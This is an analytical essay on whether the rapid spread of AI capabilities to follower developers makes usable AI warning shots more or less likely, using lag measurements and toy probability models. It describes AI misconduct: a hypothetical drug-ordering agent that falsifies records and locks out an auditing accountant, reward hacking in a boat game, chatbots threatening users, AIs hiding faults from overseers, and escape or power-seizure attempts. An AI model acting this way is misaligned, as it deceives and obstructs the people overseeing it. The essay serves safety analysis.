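# Does the Fast Spread of AI Knowledge Make Warning Shots More or Less Likely?

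## What are warning shots, and what does it mean for AI knowledge to spread fast?

In AI safety, a warning shot is an AI failure that falls far short of catastrophe but gives evidence that a larger failure of the same kind is possible. A good deal of optimism about advanced AI depends on such events. Governments tend to regulate after accidents and engineers learn from what breaks, so if small failures come first, people have some chance to prevent a large one.

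Whether warning shots happen depends partly on who is building AI. A handful of leading companies train the most capable systems, but their methods and results soon spread to other developers, and people disagree about how that affects the odds of a warning. More developers means more systems at work in more places, some of them built in haste, so it seems likely that something small will go wrong before anything large does. But more developers also raise the chances of a large failure, and if they are all close behind the leaders, everyone has less time to learn from a small one. Counting developers isn't enough to tell which effect is bigger, and the answer also depends on what qualifies as a warning.

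### How bad does a failure have to be?

AI safety researchers who debated warning shots in 2020 used the term for quite different events. One definition included anything that could create consensus among experts, even a fault that developers catch in training. The example was a program that its developers had rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, and which learned to circle through the same few targets instead of finishing the race. A second definition required that someone die or lose millions of dollars, because a warning shot was supposed to convince people who are not persuaded by ordinary evidence. A third excluded laboratory findings but did not require deaths, only that a system already in use do obvious harm. Applied to nuclear power, this definition would include Chernobyl but not laboratory studies of reactor meltdowns.

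*What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, sets the bar even higher. To count, an event must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who doubt or dismiss the risk that AI could destroy humanity. One commenter objected that COVID-19 would probably fail the equivalent test for pandemics. By a more ordinary standard, the same commenter expected plenty of warnings, such as AI employees that embezzle, assistants that threaten their users, and AI soldiers that desert.

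The effect of diffusion seems to depend on how serious an event must be to count as a warning shot. If a fault caught in training is enough, there are already many warning shots, and a single company can produce them in its own laboratory. More developers would add people who can look for such faults, but there would be plenty of warning shots without them. If the event must cause deaths or large losses, the chance of a warning shot depends on how many systems do consequential work and how carefully their operators watch them, and the number of developers ought to matter a great deal. The highest threshold is a failed attempt to seize power, which may be the only event that would convince enough sceptics. The LessWrong question expresses doubt that one will occur, since the range of ability between "too weak to frighten anyone" and "too strong to fail" may be narrow, and a system inside that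 range might well wait. Extra developers would then matter mostly if the presence of rivals gave such a system a reason not to wait.

The phrase "of the same kind" also narrows the definition. An AI system that helps a criminal break into a water company is a warning about worse crimes, but it is much weaker evidence about misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend.

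*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The essay draws this lesson from Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched it, and many people found the episode funny. If an event does real damage, it is a disaster rather than a warning shot, just as a shot that kills a driver at a checkpoint isn't called a warning shot. If it does no damage, anyone who wants to can dismiss it as a bug. So a sceptic who promises to worry after a warning shot has only promised to worry once something convinces him of the danger.

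This is a good objection to defining warning shots by how many minds they change, but a much weaker one to defining them by the evidence they provide. Whether Sydney's threats were evidence about later, more capable systems depends on how training shapes those systems, not on whether people laughed at the threats. Still, the essay is right that a warning shot may be worth nothing by itself, so we need a second term. A usable warning is a warning shot that people notice and trace to its cause early enough to complete a response.

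### What spreads, and by which routes

Diffusion is the spread of AI methods, capabilities or models from the developers who had them first to others. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by the think tank Rethink Priorities, covers nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 and uses the word for the spread of artifacts such as trained models, code and datasets. When thinking about warning shots, it helps to distinguish three things that can spread separately.

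Knowledge of a method spreads most easily, since it fits in a paper or in an engineer's head. Capability, what a system can do, is harder to pass on, because someone who knows the method still needs chips, data and people who can make a large training run work. The model itself can also spread, as the file of numbers (the weights, or trained parameters) that training produces. Anyone who has that file has the capability at once, even if they understand almost nothing about how it was made.

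"AI knowledge spreads fast" could refer to the spread of published ideas, of the ability to build a model, or of access to model weights. For GPT-3, these took different amounts of time. OpenAI published its account of the model in May 2020. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind, a well-funded rival, had a better model seven months later, and that 23 months passed before Meta released OPT-175B, a replication of about equal quality whose weights outsiders could get.

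AI knowledge spreads by several routes. Published papers describe methods, and staff who change jobs bring what the papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. A developer that is behind can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the capability without the method. Developers can even do this unintentionally, because they scrape the web for training text. Transcripts of Sydney's conversations are all over the web, and *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* recounts that users have since reported Sydney-like behaviour from other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. If those models learned the behaviour from the transcripts, faults can spread this way as well as capabilities.

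Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights gets the whole model. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* lists theft and leaks as mechanisms of diffusion, along with open publication and replication. The main route can change quickly. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, developers mostly obtained the weights of a GPT-3-like model through their own incremental research until OPT-175B came out. After that, the main route was a combination of replication and open publication, in which one group rebuilds a model and releases the weights for others to copy.

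Secrecy cannot stop AI capabilities from spreading through falling costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models what happens as developers get more performance out of each unit of computing. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that every actor gets more from its existing budget. Together, these effects mean that a large investor reaches a capability first and is well past it by the time a developer with a moderate budget gets there. If a dangerous capability spreads through falling costs alone, a leading developer will therefore have had it for a while before any follower does. A follower's accident can be the world's first warning only if the leading developer avoided such an accident or kept quiet about it.

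What happens after a model spreads depends on whether it is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. It may have thousands of operators, each seeing only their own use of it, though outside researchers can also examine its internals and may find a fault before it hurts anyone. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's servers, where the developer can keep records and cut off access, so at least one organisation could notice a failure, look up what led to it and stop it from happening again.

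The speed of diffusion is also separate from the number of developers. Diffusion is fast among three companies that hire each other's engineers every few months, and slow when a hundred companies all work two years behind the frontier. Neither factor determines how similar the systems are, which is called homogeneity. A thousand firms running copies of one open-weight model all start with the same faults, though some of them will retrain their copies and add new ones. Independent teams that reach the same capability by different methods might share very few faults. The French AI safety centre CeSIA makes similar distinctions in its description of rapid rises in AI capability, treating the speed of improvement, its smoothness, the similarity of systems and the concentration of power as separate factors. People arguing about warning shots often confuse these factors, usually by assuming that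 fast spread means many different developers.

### Five ways to lose a warning

Suppose a hospital drug supplier puts an AI agent in charge of ordering and tells it to keep recorded shortages at zero. The agent edits the stock records because that is easier than finding the drugs. When an accountant starts to check the figures, the agent locks her out of the system. Two hospitals run out of an antibiotic for a day, but nobody dies. This incident would be a warning shot, because an agent that falsifies records and obstructs its overseers could do far more damage if it ran a whole country's drug supply. We could easily miss the benefit of such a warning.

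A small failure may not come first. The first agent to discover the trick might be the one running the national supply. Or an agent at the small company might be capable enough to foresee that the accountant would notice, and leave the records alone until the stakes are higher. Fast diffusion puts agents into more warehouses, which raises the chance that one in a minor role fails early, but it also puts more agents in charge of important operations.

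If the small failure comes first, the time to act is the gap between the first noticed warning shot and the first large failure of the same kind. If finding and repairing the fault takes six months and followers lag the leading developers by two years, six months may be enough, because few other organisations will have an agent this capable. If the lag is only three months, a health ministry could buy a similar agent from a follower before the repair exists.

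People also have to notice the event. Pharmacists see shortages every winter, so the matter ends once the supplier finds some antibiotic and apologises. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis that argues for an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, lists three requirements for this step: the event has to make an impression, happen suddenly, and be unexpected to its audience. The last two are harder to meet when AI knowledge spreads fast. If small AI failures happen every week at dozens of companies, people get used to them and overlook the one that deserves attention.

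The next step is attribution, which means establishing that an AI system was a cause of the event and identifying the system and developer responsible. The accountant's manager may well suspect a dishonest colleague instead. If the agent is a closed model, its developer might have a record of what it did, although *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes, in discussing misuse, that a provider may not have kept the data and may prefer to conceal what happened. If the agent is an open-weight model that a contractor altered, the only records are on the supplier's machines, where the agent has been editing them. The 2026 analysis requires only that people believe AI was the cause. That belief may be enough to start a political reaction, but repairing the right system requires knowing which one was responsible.

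Finally, someone has to act on the warning. The developer might fix the fault in its next version while forty other firms keep running the old weights. Even great harm doesn't guarantee a response. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, yet societies have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. The paper counts a warning as successful only if it turns people against further AI development, because it holds that only a halt would be safe. It says it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response. But for a fault like the one in the drug warehouse, repairing every copy of the agent would be a good response, and the hard part would be reaching them all.

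A warning leads to action only if all five steps succeed, so its probability is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each chance is 80%, the probability is about 33%. If faster diffusion raises the chance that a small failure comes first to 95%, but cuts the chance that it leaves enough time to 60%, the probability falls to about 29%. These figures are made up, and some others would give the opposite result, but they show how a world could have more warning shots and still be slightly less likely to act on one in time.

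## How fast do AI capabilities spread from the leading developers?

In 2026, the best open-weight models have been between two and ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured the lag and how. If engineers needed six months to repair a fault revealed by a warning, a ten-month lag would give them enough time, but a two-month lag would leave them four months short.

### Why the biggest spenders get there first

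In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown use a simple mathematical model to describe how AI capabilities spread. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing. Hardware prices determine how many operations that buys, *b* = *h*(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the AI model performs, *p* = *a*(*b*). Performance therefore depends on investment, *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, the same investment yields higher performance every year, which they call the performance effect.

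The access effect, the falling price of a given level of performance, can be very large. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Suppose that three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on training, and that a model able to break into well-defended computers costs slightly more than $1 billion. When the cost drops below $1 billion, only the large developer can afford the model. The medium developer has to wait for the cost to fall by another factor of ten. AI chips have doubled their operations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms have halved the computing needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost every six and a half months, so a tenfold fall takes about 22 months. The small developer gets the capability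 22 months after the medium one. But by the time the medium developer has it, the large developer's $1 billion buys what $10 billion would have bought at the start, so the large developer has moved on to capabilities that nobody else has.

Dangerous capabilities should spread in the same order if they require high performance, but some may not require it. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, needed about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon, and a small laboratory could be the first to build such a tool.

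Pilz, Heim and Brown use the term "critical period" for the time between a large investor's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. During that time, the leading developer can share what it knows with governments and use its stronger model to build defences. Afterwards, anyone who wants to prevent harm has to deal with many more developers, some of whom won't cooperate. Discovery may come well after training. A developer that doesn't test its model thoroughly might discover the capability only after release, when it has already lost part of its head start.

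This account starts from some strong assumptions, which the paper later relaxes. It assumes that budgets stay constant, but leading developers have increased theirs much faster than others have. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders also publish less about their algorithms than they used to. Both changes lengthen the lag. But followers catch up when performance on a task has a ceiling, because a leader gains little from a better model once the task is nearly solved. Followers can also avoid the cost of training if a large investor releases its model's weights.

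In practice, followers have been much quicker than better algorithms alone would suggest. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on a general index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing as OpenAI. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years. Algorithms for language models may well improve faster than that, but followers can also hire a leader's staff or train on its models' answers, and this has very probably helped.

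### How far behind are followers in general ability?

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, using an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. For scores reached since January 2023, the first open-weight model came an average of 3.5 months after the first closed model, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot between models. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model when it came out in July 2024.

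For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This standard is lenient because an open-weight model can count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the average to six months.

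*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement, from December 3, 2026. For each open-weight model, it measures the time from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A lag measured on release day is shorter than an average over many days, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

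These comparisons are all between open-weight and closed models, but some followers also keep their models closed, and they can trail the leaders by less. In April 2026 Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, that scores 155 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had both released models at about that level in early February. So a capability can reach another large company in around two months, although a company that keeps its model closed can still monitor its users and switch the model off.

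A capability spreads further once it no longer needs a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. People can then run the capability at home, where no hosting company could notice a failure.

### How far behind are they in hacking?

Two government institutes have measured the lag in hacking ability, where a short lag is especially worrying. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested AI models for hacking ability since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, first tests models on 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest require some technical background, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts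 at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on their own. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer such networks. The networks also lack human defenders, so a model that stalls there would probably do no better against a real company. Together, the two tests give a lag of four to seven months. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

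AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 on its own benchmarks. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, four months earlier, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks. Its overall ability was similar to that of a model from December 2025, about six months earlier.

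Other estimates of the lag in hacking are similar. The security research group Lyptus Research estimated it at about 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a hacking-only version of its index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

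Followers' models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on the simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. If price limits how many people use a capability, the capability may spread suddenly when a cheap version appears.

### Why do the figures disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from what the benchmarks measure. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results on two tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding known security flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% on turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. A single figure for the lag in hacking averages over such differences.

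Developers can also tune their models to benchmarks, which makes followers look closer than they are. Public questions can end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed models on nine benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on eight with private questions. These figures come from about 110 cases in which an open-weight model matched a score that a closed model had reached first. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and some of those run the models badly.

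CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. The model scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on the private test than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. Tuning may not be the only reason the gap was smaller on the science questions, since every good model scores above 90% on them and there is little room for a difference to show.

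All of these measurements use release dates, since outsiders rarely know when a developer finished training a model. Leading companies don't always release their best models, so a follower that is four months behind the best public model may be further behind the best one in existence. Followers can hold models back too. Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But a leading company might use a model internally for months before releasing it. If an early failure happens during those months and the company discloses it, the world has more time to learn from it than the published lags suggest.

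The measurements show how old a leading model was when followers matched it. They can only include gaps that have already closed, so they don't show how long today's best model will stay unmatched. When AISI published its results in July, it warned that they did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

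About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 is also good at building complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and "also good" is a looser standard than an equal score. Even so, a head start of about five months, though shorter than many people might have expected, is close to what the backward-looking measurements would have suggested.

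### Is the spread getting faster?

AI capabilities spread from the leading developers faster now than at the start of the decade. Outsiders waited 23 months for the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, and about 14 months for one as good as GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek matched it on several benchmarks a little over four months later.

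The evidence since then is mixed. AISI's figures for hacking show the lag shrinking between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's general index shows it growing from three months to four, but the earlier estimate was too uncertain, and the two methods too different, to support a firm conclusion. On both the public and the private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and had grown by the spring of 2026. Raschka's launch-day figures for leading open-weight models show no obvious trend either: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in 2026.

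Some people expect followers to catch up completely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, but the length of tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

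Extrapolations like this have a poor record, even over short periods. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on one popular index to reach zero on December 3, 2026. He didn't believe this result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, which used another index from the same company.

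Comparisons between years are difficult. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. A test that separated the models of 2024 may be too easy to separate those of 2026, which would make followers seem to have caught up.

The leaders haven't slowed down, either. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 15 points above the highest score in May, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from. If computing power matters as much as Pilz, Heim and Brown assume, that imbalance should keep Chinese developers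 behind, but it doesn't seem to have kept them far behind yet. For planning, the safest guess is probably that a new capability will reach open-weight models in four to eight months, with hard, unfamiliar tasks taking longest.

### What can defenders do with the time?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have comparable models without safeguards. The clearest example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But someone still has to write a fix for each vulnerability and users have to install it, and five months may not be enough for both.

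The lag also delays only the risks from followers. If the leading developer's own system has a dangerous fault, it could cause the first large failure while every follower is still months behind. The time to act before such a failure can therefore be shorter than the lag. It can also be longer, since a follower won't necessarily have an accident as soon as it reaches a capability.

It is hard to tell how much the head start on Mythos Preview mattered. In early October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the model's weights in April. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence of new harm. Later that month, so many critical flaws were found in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber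 risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence for his view, because defenders had already spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. They would not have had that head start if the weights had been released in April.

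## Do more developers make a small failure more likely to come first?

When a capability spreads in months instead of years, more developers have it at the same time, and any of them could have a small accident or a large one. In the simplest model, adding developers doesn't change which kind of accident is likely to come first, but it shortens the time between a small accident and a large one.

### A model with constant failure rates

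Suppose *N* developers have the same capability. Each averages *s* small, noticeable failures and *c* large failures per year. The failures happen at random times and independently of one another. This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up.

Together, the developers have *Ns* small failures and *Nc* large ones per year. The chance that a small failure comes first is therefore *Ns*/(*Ns* + *Nc*), which simplifies to *s*/(*s* + *c*). If each developer has a small failure every two years on average (*s* = 0.5) and a large one every hundred years (*c* = 0.01), a small failure comes first 98% of the time, however many developers there are.

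The number of developers does affect the timing. The chance of at least one warning within *H* years is 1 − exp(−*NsH*), where exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Over one year, this chance rises from 63% with two developers to over 99.9% with 20. But the chance of having more than *T* years to act after the first warning is exp(−*NcT*), which falls as *N* rises.

If people trace every failure they notice, the chance of a usable warning is the chance that a small failure comes first multiplied by the chance that it leaves enough time to respond. The last two columns of the table show this chance for a two-year response and a six-month response.

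| Developers | Small failure comes first | Average wait for a small failure | Average wait for a large failure | Usable warning, two-year response | Usable warning, six-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1 year | 50 years | 94% | 97% |
| 20 | 98% | 5 weeks | 5 years | 66% | 89% |
| 100 | 98% | 1 week | 1 year | 13% | 59% |

Adding developers doesn't change the average number of warnings before a large failure, either. It is *s*/*c*, or 50, for every value of *N*. With two developers, those 50 warnings take about 50 years, and with 100 developers they take about one. So the harm from extra developers depends on how people learn. If engineers learn something from each accident that they can use at once, they might learn nearly as much from 50 accidents in a year as from 50 in half a century. But with 100 developers, a law that takes two years to pass would usually come after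 the large failure.

Economists have made similar assumptions about learning, with different results. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) finds that if regulators learn about harms from real use of AI, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that learns about the risks over time, and finds that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Gans's argument seems a poor fit for large AI failures, since some of them would be impossible to reverse.

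*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also stresses calendar time. Carlsmith examines the danger that capable AI agents will seek power in ways nobody intended, and he expects people to catch weaker agents doing this first, perhaps in tests designed to provoke it. He would rather have these warning shots early in AI development, when systems are easier to control and researchers have longer to work on the problem. If highly capable agents arrive soon after the first serious warnings, the evidence has little time to influence research or decisions, though he notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick.

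Carlsmith thinks relying on warning shots is overoptimistic even when progress is slow. Developers may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or may only hide it. For example, penalising an AI for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems can also better predict what people will catch, so warnings may become rarer without the systems becoming safer. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

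### How much does the leader's head start help?

In the model so far, every developer gets the capability on the same day. In practice, a leading developer has it alone for a while. The chance that this developer produces a warning during the lag, *L*, is 1 − exp(−*sL*). With *s* = 0.5, the chance is 63% for a lag of two years, roughly how long outsiders waited for the weights of a model like GPT-3. It is 15% for a lag of four months, closer to the recent lag of open-weight models.

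A warning during the lag is especially valuable because only the leader can have the large failure then. If 19 followers join the leader after two years, and a response also takes two years, the chance of a usable warning is 76%, compared with 66% if all 20 developers start together. If the followers join after four months, the chance is still 66%. With 99 followers, a two-year lag raises the chance from 13% to 36%, and a four-month lag raises it to 14%.

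A short head start could do more good if the leader's failures show up faster. If the leader's system is heavily used and has five noticeable small failures a year instead of one every two years, the chance of a warning within four months is 81%. The kind of deliberate testing Carlsmith describes would help even more, since it can expose a fault without putting the system in charge of anything important.

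### What if extra developers change the failure rates?

People won't notice every small failure. If they notice only a share *q*, then *qs* replaces *s* in the formulas. With *q* at 10%, the chance that a noticed small failure comes before any large one falls from 98% to 83%, and with *q* at 1%, it falls to 33%. Adding developers could lower *q* if so many accidents happen that people stop paying attention. The more capable systems Carlsmith discusses would have the same effect if they hide their faults, because there would be fewer warnings but just as many large failures.

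More developers also don't necessarily mean more use. If a hundred companies share the customers that two companies had before, each may have a fiftieth as many failures as each of those two did. The total failure rates then stay the same, and so does the 94% chance of a usable warning. But this applies only to risks that come from use. If a hundred companies each train a powerful new model, the risks that come from development are taken a hundred times.

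In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates the risk of catastrophe under both assumptions. The paper models a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the prize for all of them.

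In the first version, the total risk at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. Adding a company still makes catastrophe more likely, because each company speeds up when it has more rivals to beat and takes account of a smaller share of the total risk. Two companies use 11% of their computing for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three companies the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. In the second version, each company adds its own fixed risk. Companies may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates, from one company to five.

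Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that three companies choose the 50%. These percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more interesting than its size. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Real releases come late and leave things out, so they would reduce the risk much less. The effect of fast diffusion in this model depends heavily on whether the term means more developers, which raises the risk, or complete and immediate sharing, which lowers it.

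Followers may also be more careless than leaders. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the game. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often. The opponent's last choice had a clearer effect. When the players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

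This is fairly weak evidence that followers take more risks. The experiment supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, and they found these patterns afterwards. The effect of falling behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The participants were also online volunteers playing for small sums, and their recklessness could hurt only themselves.

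If followers are careless, how often a small failure comes first depends on which kind of failure they have more of. Suppose 18 followers join two careful developers who have the original rates, and each follower has five times as many large failures as a careful developer but the same number of small ones. A small failure then comes first 92% of the time, and the chance of a usable warning, with a two-year response, drops from 94% to about 15%. If the followers also have five times as many small failures, a small failure again comes first 98% of the time, but the chance of a usable warning is still only 16%, because the time to act depends on the large failures alone.

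In the opposite case, the followers' systems are too weak to do serious damage. Adding 18 such followers to the two careful developers raises the chance of a usable warning from 94% to 96%. More importantly, it cuts the average wait for the first warning from a year to about five weeks.

### Does the first failure involve a weaker system?

With constant rates, a large failure is as likely on the first day as on any later one. But if weak systems have mostly small failures and strong systems have large ones, more developers can improve the odds that a small failure comes first. In a simple model, capability runs from 0 to 1, and each developer climbs the scale and first fails at a random level. With *N* developers, the chance that none of them fails below level *x* is (1 − *x*) to the power *N*. The average level of the lowest failure is therefore 1/(*N* + 1), which is 0.5 for one developer,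 0.33 for two, 0.05 for 20 and 0.01 for 100. If any failure above 0.8 is a catastrophe, the lowest failure has a 20% chance of being one with one developer, 4% with two and under 1% with three.

The blogger titotal similarly argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that "idiots" rush in first. The title refers to a video-game player who charges in before his team is ready. He thinks a failed attack by a misaligned AI is a likely source of warnings. But a warning could also come from a person misusing AI, or from a well-meaning AI in a job it can't do.

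By the same arithmetic, if nobody stops after the first failure, the highest of the *N* failures comes at an average level of *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.67 for two developers and 0.95 for 20. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that the damage from AI failures rises steeply with capability, so that late failures add more damage than early ones avoid. More developers would then bring both an earlier warning and a worse disaster for anyone who ignored it.

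The argument also assumes that developers reach each level at about the same time. If followers are two years behind, one of them may well fail at level 0.1, but by then the leader could be at 0.6 and have already failed. Fast diffusion shortens this lag, which makes it more likely that the lowest failure is also the first, but only if followers build their own systems. A company that downloads a model at level 0.7 skips the lower levels, where a failure would have been small, and adds another chance of failing near the top. And if every system has the same fault, a hundred developers may fail at the same level and provide no more warning than one.

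Even a failure at a low level may not leave much calendar time. In Gan's model, capability rises slowly at first and then quickly. With three companies, the takeoff lasts about 18 months, and capability reaches the halfway point only after 15. The takeoff is shorter with more companies, lasting about 28 months with two and 15 with four. If the first failure came at the average levels above, it would come about seven months before the end in all three cases. Adding a fourth company makes the first failure come at a lower level, but the faster climb removes almost all of the extra time. Seven months might still be useful, since three-quarters of the danger in Gan's 18-month takeoff falls in the last three months.

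Critics also doubt that people would learn from a failure by a weak system. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* predicts that such a failure would look incompetent or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a "collective shrug" at AI systems that have tried to escape in laboratory tests, partly because they did so rarely and in contrived situations. If this is right, the most useful warning would come from a moderately capable system. A hundred developers could produce many failures that nobody takes seriously before one that people do, and by then little time may be left.

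### Does the least cautious developer go first?

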